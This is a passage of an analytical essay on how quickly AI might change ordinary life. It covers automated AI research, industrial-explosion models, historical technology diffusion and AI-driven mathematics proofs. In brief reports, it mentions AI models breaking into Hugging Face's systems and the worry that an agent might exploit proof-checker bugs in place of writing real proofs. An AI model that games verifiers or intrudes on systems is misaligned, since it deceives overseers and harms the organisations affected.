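This evidence suggests that the loop has probably started at Anthropic, but its strength is unknown, and a pace that doubles once and then holds steady would not be an explosion. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding.

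### Limits on a crowd of AI researchers

Most growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, argues that this can't be right in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). His example is a robot factory. However many engineers join its staff this morning, its productivity will not double in the next ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next.

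Useful research effort is therefore limited by the number of researchers or by the means of dividing and recombining their work, which Trammell calls parallelization technology, whichever is scarcer. Examples of this technology include a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If parallelization technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts of an explosion hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

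A new copy of an AI researcher starts with everything existing copies have learned, and it can read their code and experiment logs without the years of training a person would need. Trammell expects a large one-time jump for this reason. But copies also share blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. Hardly anyone has measured how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

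Computing power sets another limit, which Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett discussed in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They observed that computing for AI experiments and progress in AI software have both advanced unusually fast, each growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that the experiments matter. If labour and computing combine in AI research as labour and capital do in American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution is about 0.7, a feedback loop that runs on software alone would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research.

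Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* is more optimistic about the loops. It puts the chance of sustaining accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, 65% for research on better chips, and 80% for building more chip factories. These estimates are judgements that draw on mathematics by Halperin and Houlden, so they aren't independent of the network model. Building chip factories also requires the most concrete, machinery and electricity of the three, so if Forethought is right, the most dependable route to faster AI would involve industries outside a few research companies.

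All such odds depend on how much progress past research produced, which is also uncertain. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance has fallen by two-thirds a year since 2012, tripling efficiency each year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44 times in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. The models were tiny by current standards and the tests were easy, so the slower figure may not hold for frontier models. Still, it raises the possibility that much of the progress economists credit to better algorithms came from collecting and cleaning text.

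### Research or ordinary work?

Erdil and Barnett argued that even if the loop runs and AI becomes far better at research, most of AI's economic value would come from broad automation, meaning AI and robots doing ordinary jobs across the economy. Output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. By official estimates, privately funded research contributed 0.2 points of that. Adding public research and its wider benefits brings the total to about 0.4 points, a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from firms giving workers more equipment, and the rest from sources such as better management, learning on the job and copying good practice from other firms. The country also spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on researchers, so there is far more to gain from automating that other labour.

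Research could raise living standards much faster if AI sped it up tenfold, even though its small contribution today seems to support the forecast of a little-changed daily life. If AI did a decade of research every year, and firms put each discovery to use as readily as before, research would add 4 percentage points a year to growth, bringing the total to 5.5%. The economy would then be about 70% more productive per hour in 2035 than in 2025, instead of about 20%. Erdil and Barnett themselves expect that a technology that could automate only research would add at least a few percentage points to growth. Productivity figures also leave out most of the value of a cure to people with the disease. Science would leave living standards much as they were only if something kept discoveries from being put to use quickly.

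Their other argument is a serious objection to the forecast. To replace a scientist, they wrote, an AI needs abilities that would also let it replace most other workers. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, an American survey of what each occupation involves, and judged that only six of them, and only one of the five most important, require nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing long studies. A system that could do all of this could already do many routine jobs. Erdil and Barnett therefore expected several disruptive waves of automation to displace workers on a large scale before any explosion in science or medicine. On that view, livelihoods change before superhuman science arrives, which is the reverse of the order OpenAI expects.

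The argument is strong if AI replaces people entirely, but superhuman science doesn't require that. Benjamin Jones calculates that research could speed up tenfold with almost half of researchers' tasks still left to people. Medical scientists, for example, would still prepare tissue. Mathematicians don't do that kind of physical work, so we can infer little about mathematics from the list of medical scientists' tasks.

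Critics replied that AI may also take over AI research unusually early. AI researchers are so well paid that even a very expensive AI would be worth running. One brilliant idea can make up for many failed experiments, whereas a surgeon has to be right nearly every time. Few regulations require a human to do the work, and the companies that want to automate it know it better than any other trade and own detailed records of it. The critics also argued that a state could gain a decisive lead over its rivals by automating research on chips, weapons and computer security, even if automating shops and offices would add more to its GDP. Conditions could then change while most people still had their jobs.

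So far the critics have been closer on timing. METR's assessment suggests that AI has sped up AI research considerably but has not yet displaced workers on a large scale. It also counts against Erdil and Barnett's expectation that AI would improve mainly through more computing power. Still, speeding up researchers is different from replacing them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue in engineering and research, and describes these gaps as what separates today's AI from a system that could design its own successor. Managers and many other professionals are also paid largely to decide what is worth doing, so if AI acquires that judgement through research, it will be hard to confine its use to research.

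### Robots that build robots

None of this has yet led to physical construction. The fastest forecasts for the physical economy don't depend on new science. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, considers what would happen once AI could do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, the usual meaning of AGI (artificial general intelligence). He argues that such an AI could also operate robots. People have used remote-controlled machines for skilled physical work since the 1940s, so he thinks machines have been limited more by their controllers than by their hands.

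Binder then used input-output tables, in which the American government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A factory today is of little use without workers, who can't be manufactured, so the country consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. If robots did the work, the economy could put nearly all of its output into more robots, power plants and factories. Binder calculated that physical output would then double about once a year with the production methods of 2017, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

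These speeds apply to an economy that has already automated. The transition starts from almost no autonomous robots and a shortage of the machine tools needed to make them, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity supply would double in about four years, then again in two. Robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. The incentive would be strong because a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, but the six-week payback depends on what the robot can do.

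Households would notice the boom early, though goods might not become abundant right away. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, so Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first and more people to work in factories for a while. Later, governments that no longer needed citizens as taxpayers or soldiers might stop listening to them, as some oil-rich states do. Both livelihoods and conditions would have changed without superhuman science.

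Binder doesn't think raw materials would stop this. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would do little harm. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that chose solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants over fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Energy is a tighter limit on AI itself. Davidson and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate, it would grow more than a hundredfold in the four years it takes the electricity supply to double in Binder's boom. Data centres can take a larger share of the power and chips can become more efficient, but neither can make up such a difference for long.

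He answers the weak-links argument by saying that people whose work was automated could do whatever was left. If humans had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that nearly everyone could learn the remaining trades. He also calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error", because nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050. He is right about the size of the eventual economy, but a few years in which AI can do the work and most firms don't yet use it would be the period that OpenAI describes.

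### The least supported step

The weakest step in the argument from faster AI research to changed households is the one from an AI that keeps improving on well-specified tasks to machines that do ordinary work, much of it physical, reliably and in large numbers. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers. Binder skips this step by assuming AGI, and he wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to it and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does 5% of the tasks outside software. Erdil and Barnett inferred what a research system could do outside research from a list of job tasks and their own guesses about each.

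The evidence for what comes before this step is incomplete, but it comes from observing a real company. Binder's arithmetic for what comes after rests on records of what industries actually buy, and the main uncertainties are how much people would consume and how quickly they could build. Judging the step itself would take figures on how many hours robots work without a person intervening, how many kinds of job they can do, and what an hour of their work costs, including repairs and supervision. Better test scores are poor evidence for this step.

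## Past technologies: how long discoveries took to change ordinary life

Earlier inventions also had to get from the laboratory into workplaces and homes, and historians know roughly how long many of them took. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used this record to forecast the effects of AI. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades. OpenAI used the same phrase, "normal technology", in its November 2025 statement for the calmer of its two views of the future.

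### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology," a category in which they include electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They use the term to reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They also mean it partly as advice, since they think people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor scientific breakthroughs.

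Their forecast depends on separating invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention is the development of new methods, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. Innovation turns those methods into products. They split diffusion into early adoption, when individuals learn to use the products, and adaptation, when organisations, laws and customs change to suit them. The table draws on his July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, and his slides for the World Bank.

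| Stage | Electricity | AI in software development | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Principles of electromagnetism | Language models | Researchers crowd into the same popular ideas |
| Innovation | Electrical appliances | Coding agents | A capable model may not be a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Owners replace steam power but keep the factory layout | Programmers try out the agents | People take time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
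| Adaptation | New layouts, training and labour laws | Perhaps software made for each user or team | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

Reliability is the easiest of these limits to measure. Suppose an AI agent gets 70% of its tasks right. If it always succeeds at the same 70%, a firm can hand those tasks over and have people do the rest. If it has a 30% chance of failing at any task, someone has to check everything. Narayanan said that none of the AI agent tests his team examined could distinguish these two cases. His team then measured accuracy and reliability in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

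Safety slows adoption because developers need experience from real use to make a product safe, but people hesitate to allow that use until the product is safe. According to Narayanan's slides, this is why self-driving cars took decades. Institutions can delay adoption even longer. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) notes that air traffic controllers still work with technology from the middle of the 20th century, although everyone can see the harm the delay does.

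They wrote the guide to correct misreadings of their essay, and explained that "normal" doesn't mean predictable. Chatbots' effects on some users' mental health surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted did not happen. They expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025, but declined to describe 2035 or 2045. Narayanan went further in his July talk and said that people will have fundamentally reorganised work a couple of decades from now. So the essay supports OpenAI's prediction of a calm few years, but offers no assurance that livelihoods will stay the same after that.

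The guide also calls the core of the thesis almost tautological: AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and many steps separate a new ability from its effects on society. Most critics could accept this and still dispute that the last steps will take decades, a claim that rests mainly on historical evidence.

### Electric factories and the productivity paradox

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. At the time, factories had one large steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who switched to electricity usually replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1900, electricity supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery, according to *The Productivity Paradox*. That share did not reach 75% until 1929, according to Cutover's *AI adoption technology arrives fast changes society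 slowly*.

Electricity raised factory productivity much more once each machine had its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a drive shaft, so a factory could spread out on one floor, with machines arranged in the order of the work. Owners also had to hire and train workers differently. Narayanan says this new kind of factory took 40 years to develop.

The economist Paul David told this story in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) to explain why, as the economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987, the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The first commercial microprocessor had gone on sale in 1971, yet American output per hour grew by only about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, roughly half as fast as in the previous 25 years. David argued that firms had bought computers but had not yet reorganised around them. *The dynamo the computer and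 ChatGPT*, from the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, adds that a new technology can seem to reduce productivity at first, because firms spend money and time on learning that doesn't yet raise output.

Productivity growth roughly doubled after 1995, as David's comparison would suggest. But it fell back about ten years later, while computers and the internet were still spreading. A long delay therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain afterward.

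The 40 years also included delays that had little to do with habits. Factory owners had good reason to keep a working steam engine until it wore out, and switching to a single-storey factory usually required a new building. Conditions in each country mattered too. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright compared American and British electrification and warned against a purely technological explanation of the surge in American productivity in the 1920s. If the same motors could have different effects in two rich countries, electricity had no fixed delay, let alone one we can apply to AI.

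### Measured delays across countries

People often choose electricity and computers as examples because both were slow to change ordinary life, so a larger sample is a fairer test. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn assembled one from yearly data on how much of each technology was in use in each country. Plotted over time, the curves for a given technology tend to have a similar shape everywhere, but they start at different dates and reach different heights. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and the number of years between invention and arrival is called the adoption lag. A lower curve means the country uses the technology less intensively, even after it has arrived.

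Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, applied this method to 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 45 years. An earlier version (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) put it at 47 years. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, added newer digital and energy technologies and found an average lag of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries.

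Newer technologies have arrived sooner after their invention. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that differences between countries in how much they use a technology have narrowed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that across 25 major inventions, poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but falling further behind in how much they used them. In the larger sample of 31 technologies, developing economies used them only about half as intensively as advanced ones. AI could follow the same pattern, reaching every country almost at once but changing work mainly in a few.

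The 45-year average lag is a poor forecast for AI in a rich country. The average includes some of the world's poorest countries, which makes it too long for the United States. But it only covers the time until a technology arrives, and firms may take decades more to reorganise around it. It is more useful to know that lags have shortened over time, which is a reason not to assume that AI will take as long as electricity did.

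### Penicillin, vaccines and the atomic bomb

Some discoveries took effect much faster. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but for more than a decade nobody purified enough of the active substance, penicillin, to treat patients properly. In May 1940 a team at Oxford led by Howard Florey showed that it saved infected mice. Four years later, Allied doctors had large supplies for the Normandy landings. American production rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945, and American pharmacies began selling the drug in March 1945.

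COVID-19 vaccines reached people faster still. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna had designed its vaccine within days. Testing and the first large-scale production took most of a year, and in December Britain began to vaccinate the public with a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose of some COVID-19 vaccine. This speed depended on decades of earlier research into messenger RNA, the molecule that the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines use.

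Nuclear weapons had the quickest political effects. Chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms in December 1938. The United States then spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people to build atomic bombs. It dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender, because the Soviet Union had also just declared war on Japan. But governments clearly recognized the bomb's importance, and in January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly devoted its first resolution to atomic energy.

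The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed more than 100,000 people and destroyed the daily lives of the survivors. In most other countries, the bomb changed living conditions within weeks by introducing a new danger, but most routines, such as cooking, going to work and bringing up children, continued much as they would have without it. The same physics took much longer to reach households as a source of power. Britain opened the first full-scale nuclear power station in 1956, but nuclear power did not supply a large share of any major country's electricity until the 1970s.

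In all three cases a government facing an emergency paid for production on a huge scale, often before anyone knew whether the product would work. The people who used the new products also had to change little. Doctors already gave injections, clinics already vaccinated people, and the American air force already had a bomber it could modify to carry the weapon. Electrification was different because thousands of factory owners had to rebuild with their own money, and most were in no hurry.

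The results of superhuman science would probably spread at very different speeds. A drug that AI discovers could reach patients soon after it passes its trials, because doctors would prescribe it like any other. An AI system that could run half of a hospital's departments would require new jobs, new liability rules and perhaps a new building. Discoveries can also spread quickly without disrupting daily life. Penicillin saved many lives without much changing people's daily routines, and the COVID-19 vaccines helped people return to their old ones.

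### Instant delivery

Electricity needed power lines, motors and eventually new factories. But hundreds of millions of people can use a new AI model the day it is released, on phones and computers they already own. Many people conclude from this that AI will spread far faster than earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deployment differs from diffusion, which depends on how many people use a new ability, for how long and for what. In 2024 OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year later, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. In their view these were curious early adopters, and a year later the number had apparently only doubled. They accept that instant delivery has removed one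 bottleneck and "probably made diffusion slightly faster".

"Slightly" may be too low, as an example from the same source suggests. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, the system began to select automatically when to use a thinking model, and use of such models rose dramatically even though users had learned nothing new. A developer can bypass people's habits this way when changing a setting is enough, but not when people must change what they do with the answers.

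Employers can also decide for their staff whether to adopt a technology. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Lee Vinsel, who studies how people take up technologies, finds nothing unusual so far in the uptake of generative AI. Most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to use. But he notes that managers make the decision when they force a tool on workers. One decision in a large firm can then change the routines of thousands of people who would otherwise have waited.

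### AI that helps to install itself

Electric motors could not help factory owners work out a better layout, but AI could study how a firm works, propose a new organisation, write the software for it and train the staff. If much of the delay with past technologies came from not knowing how to reorganise, the delay with AI could be shorter.

The blogger theahura argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything a person can, including manage other AIs. To reach that point, the blogger proposes paying people to record themselves doing a task, then training the next model on the recordings. Unger and Narayanan (2026) confirm in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that companies are already rushing to collect this kind of data, but would like developers to use it for systems that work with people instead of replacing them.

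Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the important limits lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. A better model doesn't give a hospital permission to change its procedures or make two government departments cooperate. Their guide mentions that OpenAI sends engineers to work with the machinery maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on fitting AI into farm work. So in 2025, at least, installing AI still took a good deal of human help.

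This reply works best where a regulator, a court or a professional body has to agree. It is weaker for ordinary firms in competitive markets, because a new firm can start with AI in every department and has no old organisation to rebuild. If its prices are low enough, it will take its rivals' customers before those firms have adapted. It would still need people or robots for physical work, and theahura says that robotics is advancing constantly but doesn't say when that need will end.

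Theahura's argument is also more about where AI will end up than how fast it will get there. Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about the eventual limits of AI and still be right that most jobs will change slowly over the next ten years.

### Effects without adoption

Most of the historical evidence concerns technologies that people had to choose to use. AI can also affect people and organizations that haven't chosen to use it, as when models that Hugging Face was not using broke into its systems in July 2026.

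In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson found that the economy so far looked as it would with any other general-purpose technology. He also set out the opposing view that an AI able to improve itself could quickly develop frightening abilities, whereas cars changed the world without transforming themselves.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied to him in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They agreed that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption, but said their argument about misuse relies on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on making society more resilient, and had never relied on slow diffusion. They also argued that governments can't contain AI as they have partly contained nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the main techniques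 for building AI are well known and rival states can match the leading models within months.

This concession considerably limits the historical argument. The record of slow adoption suggests that routines will change little, and that livelihoods will change little for some years. It gives almost no support to the prediction that conditions will change little. AI may also be harder to control than the bomb was, because it doesn't depend on a material as scarce as uranium.

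### The authors' response to the advances of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep growing fast. The scientific advances of 2026 have tested that claim.

In July, Narayanan told AI researchers in Seoul that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, though he treated AI's solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as possible exceptions in a narrow field. AI has since proved much more famous conjectures, so he probably underestimated what it can do in mathematics. But his forecast for society doesn't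 depend on that estimate. A proof belongs to the first of his four stages, and he would expect daily life to stay the same until people used a product based on it.

He also denied that AI able to build its own successor would automatically lead to superintelligence. Such a system might only test many small changes and keep those that work, as software has done for years. Or it might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas now improve AI, which would be a far greater achievement. He expects the first kind of system to improve speed and efficiency, where a computer can easily check the result, but thinks creativity will be much harder to replace.

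The evidence for this second point is a small experiment. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers gave leading AI agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who wrote those papers then graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an August essay about the study, contrasts this with their success on tasks whose results are easy to verify. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may do better. The result is compatible with METR's finding that AI has been speeding up progress at Anthropic, since agents that do the engineering give researchers more time to think about the questions.

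In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study the bottlenecks between AI's abilities and its effects (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society. However, they no longer want the discussion to end once someone has identified a bottleneck. In medicine, for example, they ask whether drug testing could be made faster. If such work succeeds, AI will spread faster, so their forecast that this will take decades depends partly on what people choose to do about the delays.

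### From past delays to a forecast

Past cases show that a powerful invention may not quickly change how people live. Electricity was as powerful in 1900 as in 1929, but in 1900 most American factories had not yet reorganised around it. Shafts and belts were still turning in most factories in 1910, but not by 1930.

We can't work out from past technologies when AI will change ordinary life. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a delay of 40 years would put AI's equivalent of the factory reorganised around electricity in the early 2060s. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, gives the early 2050s, or the early 2030s if we halve the delay because newer technologies spread faster. The history of electricity doesn't show which starting point or delay to use. Also, only a handful of technologies have been as general as electricity, and none of them could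 do research or carry out a plan.

Comparing the causes of delay one by one is more useful. Users of AI don't have to wait for wiring or a new building, which took up part of the 40 years. They still have to learn what to trust it with, and firms and governments still have to reorganise, though AI may help with that. In the fast cases, governments paid in an emergency and users barely had to change what they did. A race between states or a serious attack could create such an emergency for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself.

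## Mathematics and theoretical science: AI leads and little else moves

Mathematicians need no laboratory, licence or factory, so if AI can do research at all, it should get ahead in mathematics first, as it did in 2026. The account in Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, begins in May, when an OpenAI model settled a moderately famous question about distances between points. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carried a million-dollar prize, in September and released hundreds more results in a single day in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

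In November 2025, OpenAI forecast that AI would make only very small discoveries in 2026. In mathematics, significant discoveries came about two years earlier than forecast, so 2026 has been a harder test of OpenAI's forecast about daily life than the company expected.

### The Riemann hypothesis and how people checked it

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis that all the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a set that mathematicians understand well. The positions of these points determine how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from the standard estimate.

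In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described Claude's failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt did raise the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line. The mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from those approaches to the hypothesis, according to TechSpot. He may have been right about the approaches, but the proof came three months later. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed 2050 for a proof with AI's help. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the million-dollar problems by the end of the year.

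Alpöge released no ordinary paper. He published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. He put the length at more than 250,000 pages, as Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported. No referee could read that much. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day after establishing four things:

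1. The hypothesis as written in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, is the real one. Experts had already vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not an easier one. Two separate tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several independent checking programs, written in different programming languages, went through the whole proof.

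*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the log Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept that day, lists 175,187 files. One of the independent checkers took 28 minutes to check them all.

Checking programs can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had never seen an agent do this unprompted, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof. It accepted the Riemann proof. A version of the Riemann proof with only 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it by computer.

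Altman's standard for superintelligence was a discovery that humans could not make on their own. The Riemann proof doesn't clearly meet it, because a person may have been close. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 940-page manuscript on the problem without AI, though Masullo says it is far from ready. It is much easier to show that AI is faster than humans.

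### Three decades of solutions in six months

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the blogger djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. AI produced some of the solutions alone, and people who relied heavily on AI produced others.

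Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that prove a general claim false) made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of the results people had reached over the past decade. These figures don't support the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes do by searching through a huge number of candidates, with little new theory.

The ranking measures attention, though, and a problem can be famous without being important. Mathematicians also build theories and pose new problems, which a count of old problems solved leaves out. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded in August that mathematics had probably sped up but that the value of the extra work was hard to measure. In some areas the number of new papers had doubled in less than a year, but the amount of insight may not have grown as much.

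OpenAI's October release gives a better idea of the failure rate. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) worked out in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. It classed 63% of those as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The model therefore produced nothing publishable on roughly nine problems in ten. But each success took an average of three hours of ordinary computing, whereas a graduate student can spend years on one such problem. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost per success very roughly between $100 and $1,000.

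### Physics, where calculation is a late step

AI has also caught up with theoretical physicists at calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists. One is to find the size of the patterns that form in a fluid as it flows over a flat plate. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer.

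OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write and run code, got 49 right in a single run, for about $2.30 each. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found the errors in their own solutions. Without web search the model still solved 46, which suggests that it has memorised much of the physics literature.

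All 50 were what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist applies a known technique to a new case. They note that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They say this is because a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has constructed a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into something a person or machine can compute. In their experience, agents that have to invent problems dwell on details that physicists find dull, and agents that get stuck rarely switch to an easier but equally interesting problem. They say they can't quantify these impressions.

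Another benchmark, *PHYRD* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It tests whether agents can derive published results and then rework them under changed assumptions. Agents still omit arguments and misunderstand the structure of a theory, as well as making algebra mistakes. Physics has no equivalent of Lean for most of this work, since a wrong argument can produce the right number. So even a science that needs only thought has the kind of bottleneck Benjamin Jones described, because calculation takes almost no effort but the earlier stages are still slow.

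### What the new 3SUM algorithm saves

3SUM is the problem of determining whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. For decades nobody improved on it by more than factors that depend on the logarithm of n, which grow very slowly. Many researchers came to believe that nobody ever would, and used that belief to argue that many other problems must be slow to solve too.

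*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) proved the belief false. Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened it. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM into a question about triangles in a network. That question can be answered by multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers and reading a small fraction of the entries in the product. Fast multiplication methods split a product into smaller products, and split those again, like the branches of a tree. The new algorithm follows only the branches that lead to an entry it needs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried this idea with other formulas and failed. It works with a formula that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, because many of the needed entries then share branches.

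The new method takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers, its share of the textbook method's steps is

(10⁹)^1.9992 / (10⁹)² = 10^(−0.0072) ≈ 0.984

The new method therefore saves about 1.6% of the work. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need almost 32 years for the textbook method and about six months less for the new one. Halving the work would require the list to contain about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

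Even the 1.6% overstates the saving, because the calculation ignores constants, the fixed factors that multiply the number of steps for a list of any length. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the constants in their method "enormous", so on any real list it would be far slower than the old one. The earlier logarithmic improvements probably also save more at this size.

Yet theorists regard the result as profound, for reasons that have little to do with running time. They had linked 3SUM to dozens of other problems to show that all of them were hard. The same links now give faster methods for many of those problems. For example, the exponent for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network drops from 3 to 2.9995. Other problems have no faster method yet, but the main reason to think them hard is gone. Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect researchers can improve the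 exponents. An exponent of 1.5 would matter a great deal in practice, and until October most experts would have called searching for one hopeless.

### How long theorems wait for a use

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One of them is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners perform constantly. Based on the running time Aaronson gives, it would save about one step in three trillion on a billion data points. He expects the ideas in these papers to be useful eventually, once people understand them and apply them to other things.

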